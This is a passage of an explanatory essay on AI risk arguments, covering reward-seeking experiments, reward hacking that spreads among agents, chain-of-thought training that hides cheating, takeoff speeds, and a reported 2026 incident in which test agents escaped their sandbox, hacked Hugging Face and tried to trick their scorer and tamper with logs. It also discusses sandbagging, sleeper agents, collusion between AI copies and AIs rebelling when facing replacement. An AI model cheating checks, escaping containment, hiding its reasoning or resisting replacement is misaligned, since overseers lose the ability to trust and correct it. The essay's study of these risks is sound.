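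He also draws on research into "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. He infers that models have some general notion of good and evil, so training them to be good in a few respects may make them good in others. The first AIs able to overpower humanity will have had this training, but they will also have been trained to get things done, which pushes them to acquire power and resources. Alexander hopes the result will be something like a workaholic who would still not murder anyone for an extra dollar, though he notes that many AIs already cheat.

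Friendliness would be less reassuring if models were friendly only because they expected a reward for it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

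In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model sides with its grader over its developers, which they call reward-seeking, by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain behaviour and an OpenAI leadership that wanted the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the copy whose grader rewarded the behaviour showed it more often than the other copy, the model was reward-seeking.

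They used this method on four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at successive stages of a training run with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average. When the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed much less over the run.

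The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

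Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests responded more to the grader than the original models did. In one test of programming style, the average gap was 86 points for a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

The study covers only one training run, and its tasks were mostly short programming exercises. Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the figures do not describe an AI the public uses. The method also cannot distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval to hide some other goal.

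Reward-seeking is somewhat coherent, since the same motive affects both which quotation marks a model uses and whether it keeps a promise. But a model that wants a high score on the task in front of it has no reason to wait years to strike. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study, thinks today's models are closer to this kind. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he doubts that recent incidents come from models that scheme consistently over long periods. But he warns that a model with a real long-term goal could look exactly like one that was gaming a test, and that this will matter more as companies train AIs on longer tasks.

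More varied training may not eliminate reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can score as well by correctly guessing what its graders want as by wanting what its developers want, so training has nothing to correct. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers address the cause of reward-seeking.

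### Whom the AIs would side with

Sleeper agents would be far more dangerous if they joined forces. Alexander imagines several bargains the cake-making AI might propose. It could approach a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals and suggest that they defeat humanity and take half the Earth each. It could offer humans the same deal against the steak robot. It could put something in the cakes that made people worse at fighting a future world-killer, hoping the world-killer would reward it. Or it could show researchers exactly what had gone wrong with its motives in return for $1 million to spend on sugar crystals.

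Having a strange goal does not by itself give a weaker AI more reason to side with other AIs than with humans. Alexander thinks humans, with their muddled priorities and complicated economy, might be better partners than another AI with a single obsession. Communists and fascists similarly both oppose today's governments but do not unite to overthrow them. AIs planning a revolt would also have to discuss it at length, and people could notice, just as the FBI usually intercepts the messages of human conspirators. Most slave revolts have failed, and the few that succeeded, such as Haiti's, mostly came after much else had gone wrong for the slaveholders.

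Yudkowsky worries that superintelligences could make binding deals with each other without exchanging any messages for people to intercept. They might have a better theory of rational decisions than humans do, one that let each AI prove it would keep its side of a bargain if the other did. Humans cannot offer such proofs, so the AIs would also have less reason to choose them as allies. Alexander agreed that such deals would be a very bad sign. But human geniuses cannot make them, so he treated the ability as one more dangerous technology that would arrive after AIs capable of good alignment research.

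Copies of a single model are a more immediate problem. Training an AI costs so much more than running it that anyone who can afford to train one can also run a huge number of copies, perhaps hundreds of millions, all communicating at inhuman speed. Alexander admitted that this sounded more worrying. If the model had a faulty goal, its copies would probably share it, so they might not need to bargain. His comparison with communists and fascists works only for AIs that want different things. Copies that each wanted a high score on their own task, as a reward-seeker might, would have less reason to unite than copies that all wanted to fill the world with crystals.

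AIs can also lead one another to misbehave without making any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to get around the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

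Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could see their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still copied the behaviour.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and Vaid had planted one cheater. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most of the experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, so they are relevant to the worry about copies, but the agents were not plotting together. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat accepted made agents treat cheating as allowed, and may also have shown them a method they would not have thought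 of.

Honest agents could do a good deal to stop this. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, only 2 did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models.

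The cheating did not last long, either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in other work.

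This means that a mostly honest group of AIs could still go wrong because of a few bad ones, especially if people are slow to catch them. It also supports Alexander's idea that AIs can help police one another. In 2026, he suggested using their rivalry. People could tell an AI that if it revealed its real alignment research, the future would include some copies of it, and that otherwise a rival AI's values would probably win and it would get nothing. This would work only if the rivals wanted different things and the AI trusted people to keep their promise.

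### Whether people could check the work

An AI's loyalty would matter much less if people could reliably check its work. The example of calculus suggests that they could, though Newton's theory of gravity suggests that they might miss an error. Newton wasn't trying to fool anyone, but a sleeper agent could deliberately put an error where people were least likely to look.

By 2026, Alexander had another reason for hope besides the relative ease of checking interpretability research. AI companies were already training their models to do machine-learning research, and he thought some of this skill should carry over to alignment. AIs might then become good at alignment research as early as they become good at plotting or designing weapons.

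He also saw reasons to doubt this. Alignment is partly a philosophical problem, and companies mostly train AIs on tasks with clear answers, plenty of data and commercial value. A misaligned AI might also "sandbag", or pretend to work on alignment while deliberately failing. AIs that can sandbag successfully might come before AIs that can solve alignment.

But Alexander thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own, since it wants its successor to share its goals rather than some other inhuman goals. So it would have to do good alignment research for itself while giving humans fake results. That would be much more work than failing, and would give people more chances to catch the AI with lie detectors, interpretability or other AIs. People who found the real research might also be able to use it, since a method for giving an AI one goal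 could well work for another.

This argument holds only if the AI cares what its successor wants. A reward-seeker of the kind Højmark and colleagues describe might care only about how people graded its work. It would do no secret research, and it would do honest research whenever that was the best way to get a good grade. Where people could not tell good research from bad, it would give them whatever looked best. So if today's models are mostly reward-seekers, as Schoen thinks, there is less reason to fear a long-term conspiracy, but more depends on how well people can check the work.

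One way to check on a model is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can make this check less useful. Google examined a small training run, separate from any of its products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

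Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought cheating was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Training could have made the model less likely to write certain words without giving it any wish to deceive.

Companies can avoid this by not penalising what models write in their reasoning, but they sometimes do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes at Anthropic mislead people about how well aligned its models are. If Anthropic uses those models' reasoning to train later ones, the later models may partly inherit the problem. Redwood adds that Anthropic does not currently rely much on reading its models'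 reasoning to assess their risks.

The same difficulty applies to evidence that models are improving. In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be because companies were fixing each generation's faults, as Alexander hoped, or because models had become better at hiding their cheating. The decline is reassuring only if the tests could catch hidden cheating.

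Alexander expects a long contest in which researchers get better at detecting scheming while AIs get better at hiding it. In the future he considers most likely, AIs as good at alignment research as the best humans arrive in the early 2030s. They do mostly good work, though some fail in strange ways that look a bit like scheming. Researchers never fully understand how the AIs think, but they develop good probes, which are tools for detecting signs of deception inside a model. They also try training AIs against the probes, which sometimes works and sometimes teaches the AIs to hide their scheming. With help from many other techniques and some luck, the probes eventually work well enough that people can trust the first superintelligences to finish the alignment work.

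Alexander finds it easy to imagine the same story with the opposite ending. He also suspects he is optimistic about these techniques because he does not understand them well enough to see their flaws, and says most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic.

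## How fast AI would move from useful to deadly

Intermediate AIs would need time to do research, people would need time to check it, and companies and governments would need time to act on it. If AI went almost directly from useful to deadly, it would hardly matter how loyal the useful AIs were.

In a March 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander listed takeoff speed fifth among six assumptions that separate optimists from pessimists. He said it mattered more than its position suggested, and that some people think almost everything depends on it. His other reasons for hope mostly concern AIs more capable than the chatbots of 2023 but not yet able to destroy the world. If AI jumped from "IQ 90" to "IQ 1000" and spent little or no time at "IQ 200", there would be no slightly weaker AIs to help.

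The time AI takes to go from useful to deadly depends on how quickly it improves and how capable it must be to kill everyone.

### The case for gradual progress

Yudkowsky has argued about takeoff since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. His main opponent is now Christiano, and Alexander described their dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

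Christiano expects the world economy's output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world has ever had.

Christiano argues that when someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still valuable one a little earlier. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much, trained an AI that only transformed the economy, and made enormous profits for six months. Competition should therefore fill most of the gaps between weaker and stronger AIs. Alexander adds that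 British economic output rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and that chess programs, computers and ships mostly improved gradually.

If Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow, people will notice that something extraordinary is happening before AI becomes deadly, and researchers can experiment on AIs slightly below the human level. In a fast takeoff, they would have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error.

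### How a smooth curve can hide a sudden change

Yudkowsky accepts that people will always be able to find something that changed gradually. But in a reply to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff, he denies that steady improvements in technology must bring steady improvements in ability or steady effects on the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate, it transforms society.

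Economic growth might also change very little beforehand. Yudkowsky mainly expects it to stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies. He expects regulation to keep many useful AIs off the market, and has seriously suggested that self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI destroys the world. AIs could also hide their abilities. If an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that kills everyone, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year.

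Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. Christiano expects AIs that are mediocre at this to come before AIs that are great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap might be a month or less, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, where a 0.2% difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can decide whether there is an explosion. If the average is 0.999, the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons after 10,000 generations.

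Alexander found the comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Any AI that can consistently improve itself will keep growing, so the important question is how quickly. If its first improvement takes a year, the next might take longer because the easiest ideas are gone, or less time because the AI is now cleverer. Its growth becomes explosive only if the extra cleverness outweighs the extra difficulty.

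He also pointed out that AI was already helping programmers a little in 2022. For superintelligence to arrive suddenly, there would have to be a long stretch in which better AI gave researchers no more help, followed by an enormous leap. He thought this needed specific evidence, and he didn't see any.

### Chimpanzees and lucky training runs

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a leap in ability is human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only humans developed mathematics, spaceships and nuclear bombs.

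Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so simple changes could make them much better at it. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it finally does. AI companies care a lot about usefulness, so they should not overlook such easy gains. Yudkowsky agrees that this should make some difference, but he thinks the human case proves that a small design change can bring a wide range of abilities at once, and that AI researchers might find such a change too. Alexander ended up giving the comparison with chimpanzees little weight.

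Soares worries that a seemingly normal training run could unexpectedly produce general intelligence. In Alexander's version of this worry, 999 runs out of 1,000 might produce a bundle of simple habits, while one produces an AI that pursues its own goals. Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point when an AI's abilities begin to work well far outside its training. An AI need not improve itself to reach this point, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

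Soares expects alignment to fail at the moment an AI's abilities jump. He argues that an AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so its abilities tend to carry over to new situations. Nothing comparable makes its goals match what its makers want. Such a jump would weaken Alexander's argument because people would have little time with intermediate AIs, and what they had learned from them would be misleading.

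One reply, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. Soares himself mentions a similar objection, that perhaps humans pulled ahead because they invented culture, and an AI that starts out with human culture has no equivalent leap to make. He chose not to argue the point further.

Recent progress has not settled the question. In the discussion of *Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review*, one commenter expected AI to keep improving fairly smoothly, unless self-improvement changed the pattern. Another replied that this assumed a sharp turn would never happen because it hadn't happened yet. Clara Collier criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an extreme form of sudden takeoff. She later withdrew that wording, but still thinks their book's story needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

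Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for his version of a slow takeoff was 69% after the debate, about four points lower than before. So even those who expect a gradual takeoff see a substantial chance of a fast one, in which case Alexander's argument fails.

### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides rely heavily on examples, which can easily be chosen to favour either. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is more systematic. It examined 38 historical trends and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

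AI Impacts found 63 events that each brought at least ten years of progress at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) classes ten of these as clear jumps of more than a century and five as clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. For the other 48, the earlier trend was too uncertain for the jump to be clearly remarkable. The ten largest clear jumps include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental missile, and nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives.

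Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a clear jump of more than a century. But AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, suggests that about 4 in 50 technologies had jumps, and its author thinks even that may be too high. Chess programs, AI Impacts' closest case to this question, showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

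The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how Yudkowsky could be right that AI's effects will be sudden even if Christiano is right that the technology will improve gradually. Planes flew faster and further each year, but they did not shorten the Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When one managed it in 1919, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled. An AI's ability to design weapons could likewise improve for years without mattering much, until it is good enough to design one that works.

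A jump far smaller than a century of progress could also ruin Alexander's plan. His window was about ten years, and 42% of the trends contained a clear jump of at least ten years of progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 42% is not an estimate of the risk from AI, but it is a reason not to treat smooth progress as certain.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

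A takeoff can be very fast without a sudden jump. Alexander made this point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), where he regretted calling gradual takeoff "slow". The essay describes a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. The model predicts about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow within 1 to 12 months.

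The last step is so quick because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson imagines a company that has just trained the first AGI and uses a tenth of the training computing power to run about 100 million copies of it. If doubling the efficiency of AI software took 4 million years of human research, the copies could do it in about a month.

They might also spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Economists often represent such a bottleneck with the formula (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ). Here L is research labour and C is computing power, both starting at 1, while a is the weight of labour and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which makes replacement fairly hard. If labour and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labour makes research only 4 times as fast. If labour has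 a weight of 70%, the limit is about 11 times, so a modest disagreement about bottlenecks can change the forecast a great deal.

Davidson was very uncertain about how fast takeoff would be. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten years.

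By late 2026, Google was automating parts of its AI research and development. Its AI agents wrote most of its production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review every change, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

In October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company's researchers and models were building the next version together and that it was starting on the self-improvement loop. Ifeng cites a Gladstone AI report in which most of the researchers interviewed, who were mainly from leading labs, expected self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was already a major factor in the lab's better models and faster releases. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google had released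 four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks.

None of this measures how much faster AI's abilities are improving. Four releases in five weeks could reflect faster product development more than faster growth in ability. AI might also be doing a lot of research that only keeps progress steady, because new ideas become harder to find. In his 2022 account, Alexander mentions research suggesting that many sciences need exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at the same rate.

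If progress accelerates, most of the gains in Davidson's model come from better software, though hardware also improves a lot. AIs can work on software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, so software progress could speed up quickly. But they would still have to wait for long training runs, and a shortage of computing power could limit even a vast number of AIs doing research.

So far, the evidence fits Christiano's expectation that AI would help more and more with research before it could do all of it. It does not show how quickly the remaining human work will disappear, or what will happen afterwards. In a June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander called self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. He thought it might stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he did not think anyone knew which.

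### What an AI would need in order to kill everyone

Even very fast progress might leave people some time if killing everyone is hard enough. Alexander says an AI would first have to control industry or invent nanotechnology, which he calls "an industrial base in a can".

The usual proposal resembles Yudkowsky's beaker illustration, in which proteins assemble simple machines in a controlled environment, and these build better ones until some can survive outside it. If Yudkowsky is right that designing such machines takes little more than human genius, the gap between useful and deadly AI will be short. Alexander mentions an AI that rediscovered many known chemical weapons within hours and came up with some that might be worse. This shows that AI can search quickly through possible molecules, but designing a self-replicating machine is a much bigger task.

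Scientists have disagreed about whether such machines are possible. In a debate that ended in 2003, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that tiny machines could build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize, replied that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat to control every atom in such a small space and too sticky to let the atoms go. Drexler said his designs did not need such fingers, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes generally work in water, which limits what they can make, and that Drexler had not explained what chemistry would work without it. Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but that doesn't mean anyone could build far tougher ones that work outside the conditions life needs.

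Alexander thinks that if nanotechnology is impossible, there would probably be no world-killer in his original sense. The danger would be more like a slave revolt, in which AIs that already run factories, power stations and armies turn on their owners. That would probably take longer, because people would first have to build the robots and hand over control. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable, and that regulation has delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by about five years. AI could spread faster because it can do much of the work of installing itself and training its users.

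### Alexander's dates, and a gap of three years

In June 2026, Alexander separately estimated how long several changes would take after AGI, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

| From AGI to | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
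| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander thinks AGI is most likely to arrive around 2031, though his median is 2034 because he allows for some much later dates. In the scenario he considers most likely, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, close to the 2040s date he gave in 2023 for world-killing AI. He calls his estimate of the gap between AGI and the point of no return a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine the other estimates.

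The ten-year median looks much like the decade he imagined in 2023, but that decade began with genius-level AI. The median is counted from AGI, which only has to be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If AI then takes four years to surpass the top geniuses and ten to reach the point of no return, superhuman AIs would have only six years to help. This estimate is rough because the two medians need not occur in the same future. But AIs might become very good at alignment research before they surpass geniuses in most other fields.

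Suppose the whole gap lasts three years. At a hundred times human speed, each AI could do 300 years of thinking, so the AIs could still do the centuries of research Alexander describes. The short gap would limit experiments more. If a large training run takes four months, as in Davidson's example, researchers could do nine in a row instead of the thirty they could do in ten years. If a new generation of AI appeared every year, people would have about three chances to learn from one and fix the next. They would also have to read and check the AIs' research at human speed.

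Anything that required cooperation across society would be even harder. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, make it and give it to billions of others. Governments would have only three years to notice the danger, negotiate a slowdown and enforce it. With a gap that short, Alexander's hope depends mostly on AIs solving alignment quickly, in a form people can check.

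Even this might fail if an AI became extraordinarily persuasive before it became good at alignment research. Alexander thinks persuasion is the easiest way for AI to reach the point of no return, because an AI doesn't need nanotechnology or robot factories if it can talk people out of stopping it.

Three years could still help a great deal. The critic of MIRI's *The Problem* thought such a period with nearly human-level AIs, which are much like Alexander's AGI, would make a takeover about three times less likely. But Alexander gives a 25% chance that people will have less than three years. If extinction were 50% likely in those cases, it would have to be only 10% likely in the rest to give his overall figure of 20%, and more than 60% of the risk would come from the fastest quarter of futures.

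## Whether a warning shot would come and be heeded

If AI goes from useful to deadly within a few years, people may need a serious scare to slow down in time. For a scare to help, an AI would have to fail visibly before it was strong enough to defeat humanity, and people would have to respond in a way that reduced the danger.

### What Alexander expected in 2023

In March 2023, Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten what would happen if people caught a few sleeper agents. The sensible response would be to suspect every AI until someone could tell which ones were safe. But people might decide that one cake-making robot had gone insane in an odd situation, and that the others, which were doing excellent work, were fine.

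He compared this to a car company that denies a fault and refuses to recall the car. With AI, the cars would join in the deception, promising that everything was fine and hiding the fault when they thought regulators were watching.

Alexander was "not too optimistic" that people would respond well to a warning shot, but two recent events had made him a little more hopeful. People had been alarmed by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, though he thought its misbehavior was comparatively mild. He also concluded from COVID that people never react appropriately but can go from underreacting to overreacting very quickly. He recalled Milton Friedman's advice that the way to change the world is to have a plan ready and wait for a crisis.

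Neither example is very reassuring. Bing's behaviour got a lot of attention but did not slow AI developers down, and OpenAI released GPT-4 about a month later. COVID kept spreading whatever people believed about it, so the evidence grew until governments could not ignore it. But when an AI fails, its makers can switch it off, and there may be no more evidence until the next failure.

The pessimists reply that a competent sleeper agent would give no warning. Alexander thought people might get lucky, though he did not count on it. In his view, an AI whose fault was in its reasoning rather than its goals might do something stupid that killed many people but not everyone.

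### Why an AI might strike too early

In a June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 50% chance that a warning shot will come before the point of no return. He meant a specific disaster or near-disaster as frightening as September 11 or the arrival of COVID.

Alexander's main reason to expect a warning shot is that AIs still fail in bizarre and uncoordinated ways. They are more likely to talk about goblins far too often than to lie in wait for the perfect moment to attack. They are also getting smarter faster than their worst mistakes are getting less stupid. At some point, an AI might be clever enough to run an important system and use it for an organised attack, but too foolish to wait until nobody could stop it. Everyone would see that the resulting disaster was deliberate.

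Even a perfectly rational AI might strike early. Companies replace their models often, so most AIs should expect to be retired before the point of no return. An AI that wants to cause trouble may do better to take a small chance of success now than to wait. Alexander adds that many people commit terrorist attacks that have no chance of achieving anything, and AIs might do the same.

The threat of replacement could make the cake-making AI rebel at much worse odds. If it could go on making cake forever, it would rebel only when it was about 94% sure of winning. But if it sees a 95% chance that its makers will soon replace it with something that makes no cake, behaving well is worth only a twentieth as much to it. It should then rebel if its chance of winning is above about 5%. Up to 19 in 20 such rebellions would fail, and each failure would be a warning.

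Whether a misaligned AI would gamble early depends on what it expects of its successor. If it expects the next model to share its goals, it loses little by being replaced and has much less reason to gamble. Alexander himself argues that a misaligned AI would secretly work to pass its goals on to its successor. An AI that expected this to succeed could wait, so the more plausible his argument is, the weaker the case for an early gamble.

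Early takeover attempts are also dangerous in themselves. If ten AIs in a row each had a 5% chance of success and people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%.

Alexander also argues that a warning shot might not come. His main reason is that an AI has to be in charge of something dangerous to cause a disaster, and people will probably be slow to put it in charge. They may give it small subsystems first and remove the errors before trusting it with more. An AI might then reach superintelligence in a laboratory before any erratic AI controls an important system, and a superintelligence would be clever enough to wait. Small failures would not be enough of a warning, because if an AI crashed a self-driving car, the company and the press could call it an ordinary bug, whatever the AI's motives.

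A warning shot is also least likely where it would help most. Erratic AIs give plenty of warning, but people may be able to catch and correct them anyway. Patient sleeper agents are much more dangerous and give almost no warning. So even if people responded perfectly to every warning shot, a 50% chance of getting one would cut the risk by less than half.

### The break-ins of 2026

A month after Alexander published his definition, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking internal tests of their hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its public models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another, but they set up a shared message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face's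 systems, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. They also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

OpenAI let two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spend a total of six days at the company investigating the agents (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the results in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

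According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to get past a check that its version of the scorer did not make. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

Other companies soon reported similar break-ins by their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*,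 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

These cases support Alexander's expectation that AIs will misbehave before they can win. They also weaken one of his arguments against a warning shot, since nobody had put the agents in charge of Hugging Face's servers. An AI that is good at hacking can take over a system that people would never have put it in charge of.

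But the agents were reckless because they cared about a test they were taking that week. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander called the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. He also mentioned Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a truly rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. A sleeper agent with a long-term goal would have had no reason to risk exposure for a better score, so the attack shows only that people will get warnings from AIs with short-term goals.

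Alexander gave another example in which an AI did think about hiding. A few months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had come across the answer key to a test it was taking. An experimental tool that puts a model's internal activity into words showed Mythos planning how to cover its tracks. But on another occasion, Mythos hacked its way onto the internet and posted details of the hack on several obscure public websites. Alexander did not know what to make of this.

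### Who saw the warnings

A failure cannot frighten the public if only the company knows about it. The first message on the agents' board dates from May 12, and an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not realise what the board was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day, ten weeks after the first message.

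Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An anonymous OpenAI employee, quoted in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, said the attack looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". This is much like the reaction Alexander feared, in which people get used to small failures and treat them as ordinary bugs.

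OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. This claim is encouraging because it means people could have caught these agents with tools they already had. It would be less encouraging if the agents had learned to keep their plans out of their reasoning.

Alexander gave OpenAI some credit for reporting the incident. But he noted that law enforcement was already investigating the attack, so the company may have confessed because it expected to be found out. If so, he asked, how many similar incidents had nobody outside the companies heard about?

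### Whether people explained it away

Unlike the car company in Alexander's comparison, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" once it was public, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". But Yudkowsky and Soares complained that OpenAI had been only partly open in July, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

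Other people did play down the attack. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public divided over whether OpenAI was apologising or advertising. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

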